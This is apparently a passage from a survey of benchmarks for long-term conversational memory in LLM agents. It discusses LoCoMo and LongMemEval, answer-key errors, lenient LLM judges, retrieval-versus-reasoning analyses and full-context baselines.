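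Ten conversations are also a small sample, no matter how many questions are asked about them, because questions about the same conversation are not independent. A system that stores information about one speaker badly will fail many of that conversation's questions. One conversation accounts for 259 questions, about 13% of the total.

### From three tasks to 1,540 questions

Later researchers mostly used only LoCoMo's question-answering task. *AMA* mentions the summarisation and dialogue tasks but evaluates only question answering. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) calls LoCoMo a conversational QA benchmark, and EvalScope's adapter supports no other task. Practical reasons probably explain most of this. The dialogue task needs a model that generates images, whereas most memory systems store text, and the summarisation task needs a more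 elaborate scorer. Question answering gives a single score that is easy to compare with other systems' results.

Researchers next dropped the adversarial questions, leaving 1,540 of the 1,986 questions, and this subset has become the default. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) excludes the adversarial questions "following prior work", *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) follows "the canonical protocol", and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains that they are not part of the standard setting. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) quotes a co-founder of Mem0, a company that makes a memory system, as saying that the benchmark "explicitly requires evaluation only on Categories 1–4". Yet Maharana and colleagues included the adversarial questions in their own overall scores.

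Shared evaluation code did much to make excluding category 5 standard practice. *MemForest* (2026) traces the exclusion to the public code of two memory systems, Mem0 and EverMemOS. Anyone who wants to compare a new system with published results will run that code and exclude the category too.

The exclusion raises scores considerably. *CoMem* (2026) is one of the few papers to score all 1,986 questions, with an LLM judge for the first four categories and a refusal rule for the fifth. Its table gives results by category, from which the score on the smaller set follows:

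| System | All 1,986 questions | Without adversarial | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMem, fine-tuned | 38.3% | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| KV-Direct | 34.6% | 43.8% | 2.7% |
| CoMem, not fine-tuned | 29.2% | 37.3% | 1.1% |
| StreamingLLM | 25.6% | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| InfLLM | 22.2% | 26.4% | 7.6% |

Dropping the adversarial questions raises scores by 4 to 10 points and doesn't change the ranking. But every system in the table declines to answer fewer than one in twelve of the unanswerable questions, and the middle column doesn't show this.

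Some reasons for leaving these questions out go beyond custom. According to *ATANT v1.1*, 444 of the 446 are impossible to score because the data file has no known answer for them. That is true for a program that compares the reply with a stored text, but the original scoring rule checks whether the agent declined, which requires no stored answer. The questions can therefore be kept and scored that way.

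*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* objects that the adversarial questions mainly test whether a model can detect that a question is unanswerable, not whether it remembers. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) argues that rewarding "no information available" also rewards a system for throwing information away. An agent that stored nothing and declined every question would get full marks in this category and 22.5% overall. *CoMem*'s results are consistent with this concern, since the two systems that do worst on answerable questions do best on adversarial ones. GPT-4-turbo's score of 70.2 with half the history missing also fits.

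This is a good argument against adding the two kinds of question together, but a weaker one for ignoring one of them. An agent that confidently but wrongly says Ben has a dog has a memory fault that users will notice, and a test with only answerable questions never penalises a guess. *MemForest* sensibly reports results on the adversarial questions separately, under the same instructions for every system, even though a rival, MemoryOS, does best on them. LongMemEval also includes 30 questions with false premises among its 500.

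*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* reports totals with and without the adversarial category, on the principle that researchers may not exclude questions because their system does badly on them. The principle is right, but the scoring seems wrong. The paper describes the known answers in this category as ordinary statements, such as "self-care is important", and concludes that the questions test wordiness rather than refusal. In the released file, adversarial questions have a separate entry for the tempting wrong answer, and these statements look like such entries. If they were scored as correct, systems gained points for giving the wrong answer and lost points for declining to answer.

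The change of metric makes comparison over time harder still. Maharana and colleagues used token F1, and many later papers use an LLM judge. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* applied both to the same replies and found that the scores differed by an average of 27.5 points across the question types. A judged accuracy of 65% on the released set is therefore not evidence of progress from the 37.8 reported in 2024. The conversations, the mix of questions and the scoring method have all changed, and later checks found errors in the answer key.

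Single-hop questions make up 42% of the full released set and 55% of the 1,540 questions typically scored. So more than half of a typical LoCoMo score now reflects whether a system can look up one fact from one session when asked. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) builds on the same benchmark to test whether systems use relevant memories without being asked for them.

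## How do question-answering tests separate retrieval from reasoning?

When an agent answers a direct question wrongly, the memory system may have missed the evidence, or the model may have received it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Testers can tell these failures apart by repeating the question in the oracle setting, where the model receives only the evidence. If the model answers correctly, the memory system was at fault.

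*EvalMem* (2026) describes a case from LoCoMo. The question concerns a speaker's hand-painted bowl, and the known answer is "art and self-expression". A memory system called MEMBOX replied, "The meaning is not specified." When the same model received the one turn that contains the evidence, it answered correctly. MEMBOX had not retrieved that turn among its ten items, so this was a retrieval failure.

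Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval so that testers can make this comparison across a whole benchmark.

### How LongMemEval hides a fact

Each of the 500 test items has four parts:

(S, q, t_q, a)

Each test item consists of a history S, a user's question q, the question's date t_q, and the known answer a. The history is a sequence of dated sessions between the user and an assistant, and t_q is later than the last session. The system receives the sessions one at a time and the question only at the end, so it has to select what to store before the question arrives.

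The questions cover five abilities:

| Ability | What the user said earlier | Question | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | The commute takes 45 minutes each way | How long is my commute? | 45 minutes each way |
| Multi-session reasoning | Mentions of two guitars, a piano and a drum set, in separate sessions | How many instruments do I own? | Four |
| Knowledge updates | A family trip to Hawaii, then one to Paris | Where was my most recent family trip? | Paris |
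| Temporal reasoning | A museum visit with a friend in January, another with Dad in March | How many months since I last went to a museum with a friend? (asked in June) | Five |
| Abstention | Fish tanks of 10 and 20 gallons | How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned one |

Information extraction also includes recalling things the assistant said, such as the name of a restaurant in Rome that it recommended. LoCoMo cannot test this because its conversations are between two people.

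To write the questions, Wu and colleagues listed 164 user attributes, such as occupation or pets. A language model wrote background stories about these attributes and proposed roughly 1,000 questions per type. Human experts kept about 5% of the questions, rewrote most of those, and split each answer into one or more evidence statements. The same model then played the user and worked each statement into a chat about some task.

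In one example, the user asks for help with a résumé and mentions working ten extra hours a week during peak campaign seasons. In another session, the user mentions that a normal week is 40 hours. The question is how long a peak week is. The answer, 50 hours, appears in neither session, so the system has to retrieve both numbers and add them. Indirect mentions like these make indexing harder, because a system that saves only what users announce about themselves would miss both numbers. Experts edited about 70% of these chats, partly because the model phrased dates too formally.

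Finally, a program inserts the evidence sessions among unrelated ones. Half of the unrelated sessions are simulated chats about other attributes, and the rest come from two public collections of conversations with assistants. LongMemEval-S has around 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, which now fits easily into many models' context windows. LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. The program leaves out sessions that would contradict the evidence. This keeps the reference answers correct, but real histories are probably less consistent.

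### The preference questions

About 6% of the questions have many acceptable replies, so the known answer is a rubric. For example, a user who has mentioned owning a Sony camera later asks for accessories that would complement "my photography setup". The rubric for this question is a preference for Sony-compatible suggestions. The judge accepts any reply that recalls and uses the personal information correctly, even if it does not cover every point in the rubric.

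The preference questions are the closest LongMemEval comes to open-ended evaluation. The user asks for advice, not for what the agent remembers. But the words "my photography setup" still indicate that the history matters and provide search terms, unlike a request for a birthday cake recipe. The preference questions also have little influence on the total, since an agent that failed all of them could still score 94%.

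The LLM judge, GPT-4o, gets different instructions for different question types. For temporal questions, it accepts 19 days when the answer is 18. For knowledge updates, it accepts a reply that mentions outdated information as long as the reply also gives the required updated answer. Wu and colleagues checked its verdicts on two models' answers to 30 questions of each type. Agreement with human experts averaged 98% for one model and 97% for the other. It was lowest, at 90%, for one model's preference replies and the other's abstentions, where replies were most open.

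### The same question with less history

Wu and colleagues gave each model either the evidence sessions alone or the whole LongMemEval-S history, with no memory system in either case. These are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Evidence sessions only | Whole history | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 60.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 45.4 | 25.6 |
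| Phi-3 14B | 70.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 66.0 | 34.2 | 31.8 |

All of these models date from 2024, so the table is more useful for illustrating the method than for its scores. GPT-4o failed on 13% of the questions even with perfect retrieval, so these were reading failures. It lost a further 26 points when it had to find the evidence among some 50 sessions. The larger Llama model did slightly better than the smaller one with the evidence alone, but 12 points worse with the whole history. From the whole-history scores alone, a tester might have concluded that the larger model was worse at reasoning.

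The oracle score depends on how the model reads the evidence, so it is not a fixed ceiling. In another experiment with perfect retrieval, Wu and colleagues presented the evidence sessions either as plain text or in JSON, a structured data format. The model either answered directly or first wrote down the relevant information from each session, a technique called Chain-of-Note. When answering directly, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with JSON and 86.2% with plain text. When it took notes first, it scored 92.4% with JSON and 91.0% with plain text. The model, questions and evidence were the same throughout, so the 10-point difference between the lowest and highest scores came from presentation and instructions alone.

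Notes helped much less when the model had to read the whole history. With notes, GPT-4o's score rose from 60.6% to 64.0%, while the larger Llama model's score fell from 33.4% to 28.6%.

### Better search, and when it stops helping

A real memory system has to find the evidence itself. On LongMemEval-M, Wu and colleagues varied both the text that the system stores and the key that the search compares with the question. One improvement was to add short extracted facts about the user to the key, while keeping the full text as the stored value. With ten retrieved items, the results in percent were:

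| Stored text | Search key | Recall at 10 | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | The round | 69.2 | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Round | The round plus facts | 78.4 | 72.0 | 57.2 |
| Session | The session | 78.3 | 67.6 | 46.4 |
| Session | The session plus facts | 86.2 | 70.0 | 49.0 |

Adding facts to the key improved both recall and accuracy in every row. Searching by the facts alone was worse than searching by the full text. For temporal questions, it also helped to have GPT-4o work out a date range from the question and then to search only within that range. Llama 3.1 8B was too weak for this because it often invented a date range for questions that implied none.

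Higher recall does not always bring higher accuracy, so measuring only retrieval can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Storing whole sessions gave the highest recall, partly because finding the right session is easier than finding the right round within it, but both models reached their best accuracy with rounds. With sessions and facts, going from five retrieved items to ten raised recall from 73.2% to 86.2%, while the smaller model's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.0%. The extra sessions contained more of the evidence, but also a lot of text that the model handled badly.

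Because human annotators marked where the evidence is, Wu and colleagues could also sort every answer by whether the search had succeeded. For GPT-4o with their best design, the 500 questions divide as follows:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search found all the evidence | 64.0% | 14.8% |
| Search missed some evidence | 8.0% | 13.2% |

Slightly more than half of the wrong answers came after a successful search. Some retrieval failures are harmless. The 8% of answers that were correct despite a failed search were mostly answers to knowledge-update questions. For instance, the search found the family's trip to Paris but missed their earlier trip to Hawaii, and the model needed only the Paris trip.

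### ChatGPT in August 2024

Information can also be lost before any search. In early August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial products, ChatGPT and Coze, with 97 of the questions. Annotators typed in short histories of three to six sessions, then asked the question in a new session. Using GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly and Coze answered 33.0%. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it read the history directly.

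ChatGPT scored higher with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, at 71.1%, so the model's reasoning ability is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The annotators noticed that ChatGPT usually saved a fact as soon as the user mentioned it but often altered it later, when it compressed its notes. Coze often failed to record facts that users mentioned only indirectly. Both are indexing failures, so better retrieval or reading could not have recovered the lost information.

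These numbers describe a version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI has since replaced. The test also left out abstention, some temporal questions, and all questions about what the assistant had said, because neither product stored its own replies.

### What counts as a reasoning error

With more recent memory systems, most errors on LongMemEval come after retrieval. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) examines 118 errors and attributes 74.6% to reasoning and 25.4% to retrieval. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) attributes 27 of 31 failures on LongMemEval-S to reasoning and only one to retrieval. On LoCoMo, it attributes 63.5% to reasoning and 27.2% to retrieval. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that production memory systems answered at most 33.8% of its hard questions, while a model that was given the evidence answered 80–85%. Even so, a simple search could find the evidence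 in most of the failed cases, and the systems had not used it.

"Reasoning error" generally means only that the answer was wrong although the evidence was available. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) breaks these errors down by type. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, answered 306 LongMemEval questions in the oracle setting and got 36 wrong. In 16 of these, it failed to track something that changed or accumulated over several sessions. In ten, it answered when it should have abstained, and only one was a failure of reasoning in the narrow sense.

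Letting the model reason at length before answering should have helped if its errors came from too little reasoning. On 50 multi-session questions, longer reasoning corrected three wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding software that keeps an explicit record of the current state raised the scores of six memory systems by an average of 20.9 points on the same task.

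Changing how a system indexes memories may fix an error that appears at the reading stage. A system can store four separate mentions of instruments and leave the model to count them, or it can keep a running list and update it after each session. The first design will produce more "reasoning errors", even if both use the same model.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the successor to LongMemEval, also attributes reading errors partly to the memory system, because that system chooses which evidence to show the model and how to present it. One system it tested retrieved evidence much better than the baseline but was no better at abstaining when a question had a false premise. It passed relevant-looking evidence straight to the model, which could then use it to answer the question. Another system, which was instructed to point out false premises, abstained more reliably.

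### Most questions need only one or two sessions

The questions in these benchmarks rarely require the system to gather much information, so the dominance of reasoning errors does not show that retrieval is nearly solved. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) counted how many earlier sessions each question depends on. They found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's depend on at most two sessions, with averages of 1.3 and 1.9.

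The questions are still not trivial. The one about peak working hours needs only two sessions, but the model has to find two numbers and combine them. Wu and colleagues are right that most of their questions need more than one session. But a system can do well on either benchmark without having to collect, say, three months of expenses.

These counts also depend on how evidence is labeled. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* gives about 1.5 evidence turns per question for LongMemEval-S. Every evidence session contains at least one evidence turn, so this figure and the average of 1.9 evidence sessions cannot describe the same evidence.

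Uddin and colleagues built their own benchmark, Memora, to require more. It simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter, with an average of 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions per user. A question depends on 5.3 earlier sessions on average in the weekly version and 28.4 in the quarterly one. There are three tasks:

- Remembering: the user asks what is on the to-do list, and the agent has to collect the items from several sessions.
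- Reasoning: the user asks whether grocery spending is within budget. The budget is $100 and the purchases were $45.50 and $30.25, so $24.25 remains.
- Recommending: the user asks for a film, having first praised Christopher Nolan's films and later grown bored of them.

The last of these is an ordinary request, like LongMemEval's preference questions, but the preference has changed since the user first expressed it.

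Memora also penalises outdated information, which LongMemEval's judge tolerates. Each question has criteria for what the reply must include and what it must leave out. Uddin and colleagues combine them in a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

FAMA = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *A*))

*P* is the share of required items that the reply includes, and *A* is the share of outdated items that it omits. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of criteria. Suppose the to-do list has three current tasks and one the user has cancelled. A reply that lists all four has *P* = 1, *A* = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75. It would score 1 under a measure that covered only the current tasks.

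The scores below, out of 100, are for the weekly and quarterly versions:

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no memory system | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 → 40.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 → 15.2 | 68.9 → 45.6 | 18.0 → 1.0 |

In the weekly version, A-Mem was the best of all the systems at remembering but the worst at recommending, while MemoBase was the best at recommending and much weaker at remembering. This is early evidence that a test of recall does not predict how well an agent will use what it has stored, though it is not conclusive because a film suggestion can satisfy the criteria by luck. In the quarterly version, GPT-5.2 beat all six memory systems at recommending, even though it received only as much of the history as fitted into its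 context window.

The reasoning scores should also be read with some caution. Every memory system used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to write its answers. Uddin and colleagues report no oracle setting, where the model is given the correct evidence, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty lies in reading. They inspected 25 of the best memory system's reasoning errors by hand, and in all 25 the system had retrieved only part of what it needed. The same was true of 18 of 25 remembering errors. Most recommendation errors (16 of 25) instead came from preferences that the user had since dropped.

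So retrieval became the main problem again when the evidence was spread over many sessions. The same may happen when nobody asks for the fact directly. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), agents must fill in the details of a software command from what the user said earlier, and the user's request only implies which details matter. Missed retrieval was the largest category of error even for strong systems, although they failed to use evidence they had retrieved more often than weak systems did. The share of errors that come from reasoning therefore depends on the questions as well as the systems. Retrieval is about as easy as it can be when a direct question names its topic and needs evidence from only one or two sessions.

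### Feeding in the history piece by piece

Another way to separate retrieval from reasoning is to give the same systems tasks that depend on the two to different degrees. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) does this with a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench. The benchmark splits long texts into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens and sends them to the agent one at a time, each in a user message with an instruction to memorise it. After the last chunk, the agent answers a series of questions. The ICLR 2026 version has 2,071 questions.

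Asking many questions about one history greatly reduces the amount of text a memory system has to process. In LongMemEval, every question has its own history, so the system must process at least 115,000 tokens for each answer. Hu and colleagues rearranged part of LongMemEval into five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens each, with 300 questions in total. As with LoCoMo's ten conversations, however, questions about the same history are not independent.

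Some tasks require finding a particular passage, while others, such as summarising a novel or solving a detective story, require understanding the whole text. The results differ between the two kinds. On the rearranged LongMemEval questions, GPT-4o-mini scored higher when a simple keyword search chose what it read (45.3%) than when it kept as much of the dialogue as possible in its prompt (30.7%). On the detective stories, it scored higher with the long prompt (63.4%) than with the search (52.1%).

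The first comparison somewhat disadvantages the long prompt, because the dialogues exceed GPT-4o-mini's context window and the prompt loses the oldest chunks. GPT-4.1-mini, whose window fits the full dialogues, scored 55.7% without search. The detective stories, which average 124,000 tokens, are a better test of what a search leaves out.

Hu and colleagues also test whether agents replace old facts with new ones. In their FactConsolidation task, the agent is given a long list of statements in which later ones contradict earlier ones, and is told to trust the later ones. The single-hop questions include which country a tool originated in, and the multi-hop questions include where a person's spouse died. When the list was 262,000 tokens long, no system got more than 7% of the multi-hop questions right.

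Such a low score could mean that the questions are faulty. To check, Hu and colleagues gave shorter lists to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. It answered 80% of the multi-hop questions correctly when the list was 6,000 tokens long, but only 14% when it was 32,000 tokens long. The questions are therefore answerable, and the model could do the reasoning when there was little else to read. Both lists fit into its context window, so the drop comes from the difficulty of picking the right statements out of a longer text.

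However, most of this material is not conversation. Telling an agent to memorise a chunk of a novel also signals that the text matters, whereas a user who mentions a nut allergy while planning a hike gives no such signal.

### Checking what the system stored

Unlike these comparisons, *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests the memory store directly, by scoring three operations separately. Its data set covers 20 simulated users, with 3,467 questions and a list of the 14,948 facts that a memory system should save from their conversations. One version has about 160,000 tokens per user. The other adds unrelated dialogue to bring the total to a million.

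After each session that contains facts to save or questions to answer, the tester examines the system at once. For extraction, the main measure is the share of the listed facts that the system has saved. For updating, it is the share of changed facts that the system has changed correctly. For question answering, the system retrieves 20 memories, GPT-4o answers from them, and the measure is the share of correct answers. In percent, for the shorter and the longer version:

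| System | Facts saved | Facts updated | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| Zep | not measurable | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 |

MemOS leads in every column. HaluMem and MemOS share several authors, so an independent replication would be welcome.

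Much of the loss occurs before anyone asks a question. In the shorter version, every measurable system except MemOS saved fewer than half of the facts. This also hurts updating, because a system cannot correct a fact it never stored. However, saving more also lets in false information. Chen and colleagues planted false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In the shorter version, MemOS ignored only 45% of them, while Memobase, which saves very little, ignored 81%.

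Three of the systems scored almost the same on question answering in the shorter version, between 53.0% and 55.5%, but they updated between 16.4% and 47.3% of the changed facts. Only 180 of the questions test updates, so a system that rarely updates anything loses few points. On the longer version, Mem0 saved only 3.2% of the facts but answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. This is probably because 24% of the questions ask about something the user never mentioned. The correct response to those questions is to abstain, which is easy for a system with a nearly empty memory. A tester who saw only the final score could not have known that Mem0 had stored so little.

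HaluMem does not score retrieval separately, so a wrong answer can still come from either the search or the model. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds some of the missing comparisons, using Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, and the questions for eight users from HaluMem's longer version. The model answered 47.8% of the questions correctly when it searched for the five most relevant memories. It scored 51.9% when the prompt contained all the facts it had extracted, and 64.0% when the prompt contained the benchmark's own correct facts instead, so faulty extraction lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

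Unlike the oracle in LongMemEval, this one puts all the correct facts in the prompt, not only those the question needs, so the model still has to find the relevant ones. The judge also gave no partial credit. Even so, accuracy varied widely by question type. The model correctly answered 74.3% of the questions about a single fact and 40.5% of those that combine several. It did worst, at 34.4%, on questions that require applying a known preference to a new situation.

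## How far can a high question-answering score be trusted?

By late 2026, the best published scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval were above 90%. Scores that high are good evidence that a system can usually find and report a plainly stated fact when asked. A lead of two or three points over a rival is weak evidence that the system remembers better, and a high score doesn't establish that the system needed a memory system to answer the questions.

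*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo for a system from Zhu and Wu's company, Zero Labs. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from an academic group, reports 91.0% on LongMemEval and 86.5% on LoCoMo with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. Its LoCoMo score rises to 94.0% when Claude Opus 5.5 both builds the memory and answers the questions. The vendors' figures below come from the *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026), published by Mem0, which competes with the other companies listed. All LoCoMo scores are for the usual 1,540 questions, which exclude the adversarial ones.

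| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero Memory | 93.6% | 95.6% | Company paper |
| ContextFact with Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | – | Academic paper |
| ContextFact with Qwen3.5-27B | 86.5% | 91.0% | Academic paper |
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 94.4% | Vendor |
| Zep | 94.7% | 71.2% | Vendor |
| ByteRover | 92.2% or 96.1% | 92.8% | Vendor |

ByteRover has published both of its LoCoMo figures. It also tested Zep on LoCoMo and reports a score of 75.1%, almost 20 points below Zep's own figure.

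### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 errors in the known answers to the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One known answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only says "this beauty", and the image caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search string for finding the photo, which no memory system reads. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date for "last Saturday". In 24 cases, the question attributes to one speaker something the other said.

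Suppose a system answers every question correctly and gets no credit where the known answer is wrong. It then scores 1,441 ÷ 1,540 = 93.6%. A higher score means that the judge accepted some replies to the flawed questions, and the minimum number is easy to work out:

flawed questions credited ≥ (score × 1,540) − 1,441

Zep's 94.7% corresponds to about 1,458 accepted replies, so at least 17 of them were to flawed questions. ByteRover's 96.1% corresponds to about 1,480, so at least 39 were. These minimums assume that each system answered all of the other 1,441 questions correctly. If ByteRover got 97% of those right, the judge must have accepted its replies to 82 of the 99 flawed ones. The best LoCoMo run in *Agent Zero Memory* scored 93.57%, which corresponds to 1,441 accepted replies. Under strict marking, a system would have to answer every unflawed question correctly to reach that score.

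None of this proves cheating. A lenient judge might accept "a red sports car" for the Ferrari. The answering model might also make the same mistake as the key, such as confusing the two speakers. Or developers may have adjusted their prompts to the public questions until the replies matched. None of these explanations would mean that the agent remembers better, and the total score can't be used to tell them apart.

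Penfield Labs do not state in the audit whether they have a commercial interest in memory systems, but they published all 99 errors with the scripts so that others can check them. For *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked 314 LoCoMo questions and found wrong answers in the answer key for 19, or 6.1%. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reports many of the same errors, found before its team read the audit. *Mnemosyne* (2025) had already reported inaccurate answers, mainly in the open-domain category. Zep, during a dispute with Mem0, complained about wrong speakers and ambiguous questions, such as one that asks when someone went camping, although they camped in both July and August. All of these critics were testing their own memory systems, and a faulty answer key can lower their scores. But they found the same kinds of error separately, and the audit and *LazyMem*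 both found error rates close to 6%.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. When a system scores 92.5%, the judge has rejected about 115 replies, and up to 99 of those could be correct replies to flawed questions. Annotators for *MemTrace* examined memory systems' failures until they had found 160 that were the systems' fault. They set aside another 67 that were caused by faulty annotation, more than a quarter of the cases they examined.

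Developers can easily correct the 99 answers or report a second score on the other 1,441 questions. LongMemEval has had less scrutiny, though *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* mentions a few similar reports in its public repository.

### A judge that accepts vague answers

Penfield Labs also tested the judge. They generated a wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark it with the instructions used in published evaluations. The answers were on the right topic but contained none of the required details. The judge accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

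Suppose a system is asked what Ana took up after her knee injury, and the correct answer is swimming. "She took up cycling" would usually fail, but "She found a new way to stay active" might well pass. A system that finds the right conversation but misses the relevant sentence will tend to give vague replies like the second one.

The effect on a score can be large. If a system really knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions, and the judge accepts a share *f* of its wrong replies, then:

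score = *a* + *f*(1 − *a*)

If the judge accepts every correct reply, a system that remembers 80% of the answers and gives vague replies to the other questions would score 0.80 + 0.628 × 0.20 = 92.6%. With the same memory, it would score 0.80 + 0.11 × 0.20 = 82.2% if it guessed specific details instead.

The 62.8% is closer to a worst case than to a normal error rate, because Penfield Labs wrote the answers to fool the judge. Checks on real replies are more reassuring. *LazyMem* had annotators review every verdict. For the paper's own system, they found no judge errors on 100 LongMemEval questions, and the only errors on LoCoMo were correct replies marked wrong. For *A-TMA* (2026), a person marked 100 replies without seeing which system had written them or what the judge had decided. The person and the judge agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable (kappa 0.85). When partly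 correct replies also had to be separated from fully correct ones, agreement on the LoCoMo replies was only 72% (kappa 0.58). Many of the disagreements concerned relative dates or answers that left out a required detail. *MemTrace* found only three judge errors, but it checked only replies that the judge had marked wrong, so it could not have found any that the judge wrongly accepted.

Judges also err in different directions. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language memory benchmark, includes a manual review of two judges' errors. Among the errors that changed the verdict, POLLUX was too strict 37 times and too lenient 21 times, while DeepSeek-R1 was too strict 11 times and too lenient 36 times. On 1,543 questions, these errors would lower a score by 1.0 point under POLLUX and raise it by 1.6 points under DeepSeek-R1. Switching judges could therefore change a system's score by 2.7 points, more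 than the gap between many adjacent systems on a leaderboard.

The judge's instructions also affect the score. In *Memanto*, Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) gained 2.2 points on LongMemEval by switching to another system's prompts, and they attribute the gain to prompt optimisation. But they replaced both the answering model's prompt and the judge's, so some of the gain may come from more lenient marking.

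To find out how lenient a judge is, testers can give it deliberately wrong answers, both vague and specific, and publish the share it accepts. They should also check by hand a sample of the replies it accepted from each system. Most error analyses cover only rejected replies, so they cannot reveal wrong answers that the judge accepted.

### When the whole history fits in the prompt

A LongMemEval-S history has about 115,000 tokens, and many current models accept a million. Penfield Labs conclude that the benchmark tests the context window rather than memory. Full-context baselines show how much a memory system adds. These are accuracies on LongMemEval in percent:

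| Answering model | Whole history in the prompt | Best memory system in the same paper | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8 | 64.6 | *MemFit* (2026) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6 | 84.9 | *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | 65.6 | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.2 | 91.0 | Huang and colleagues |

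In every row, the best memory system is the one the paper introduces, so these comparisons probably overstate how well memory systems perform. Huang and colleagues ran seven existing memory systems with Qwen3.5-27B, and only two beat the 83.2% that the model scored without one.

Full context also does well on LoCoMo, whose conversations are only about 20,000 tokens long. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 84.0%, higher than nine of ten existing memory systems.

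A model can answer poorly even when the whole history fits in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four open models scored between 19.2% and 38.0% on LongMemEval with the full history. The lowest-scoring model, from Mistral, reached 57.4% when it read only what a search selected. Stronger models also lose accuracy with long prompts. When Huang and colleagues gave two models only the sessions that contain the evidence, accuracy on multi-session and temporal questions was 4.6 to 17.4 points higher than with the full history.

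A good memory system could in principle achieve that gain, but many lose information before any search. Huang and colleagues put each system's entire memory store into the prompt, so retrieval could not fail. On LoCoMo's single-hop questions, all seven stores they tested gave lower accuracy than the raw dialogue.

Penfield Labs overstate their point, though. ContextFact reached its 91.0% on LongMemEval-S with an average of 2,854 tokens of memory per question, while the full history took 103,726. Scoring higher than the full history with less than 3% of the text is an achievement. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show this reduction, so a memory system's score should come with the number of tokens it used and a full-context baseline for the same model.

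### How long a history has to be before search pays

In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) of Salesforce note that a new user has no history and that an hour of conversation a day produces only about 100,000 tokens in four weeks. They therefore compared full context with Mem0 on histories of 2 to 300 conversations.

ConvoMem has 75,336 questions. A question could enter the benchmark only if models reliably answered it from the evidence alone, and fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed all the checks. The same process produced ConvoMem's unrelated conversations, whereas half of those in LongMemEval come from public chat collections. Pakhomov and colleagues worry that a system could recognise LongMemEval's evidence sessions by their style.

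For histories of under 150 conversations, full context scored 70–82% on the hardest questions with evidence in several messages, while Mem0 scored 30–45%. On simple facts about the user, they scored 94.7% and 77.5% respectively for the shortest histories. By 300 conversations, full context had fallen to about 84% on questions that need one piece of evidence, and Mem0 to 61%. On questions that need six pieces, full context scored about 83% and Mem0 25%. LoCoMo and LongMemEval consist mostly of questions about one or two sessions, so they would miss most of that difference.

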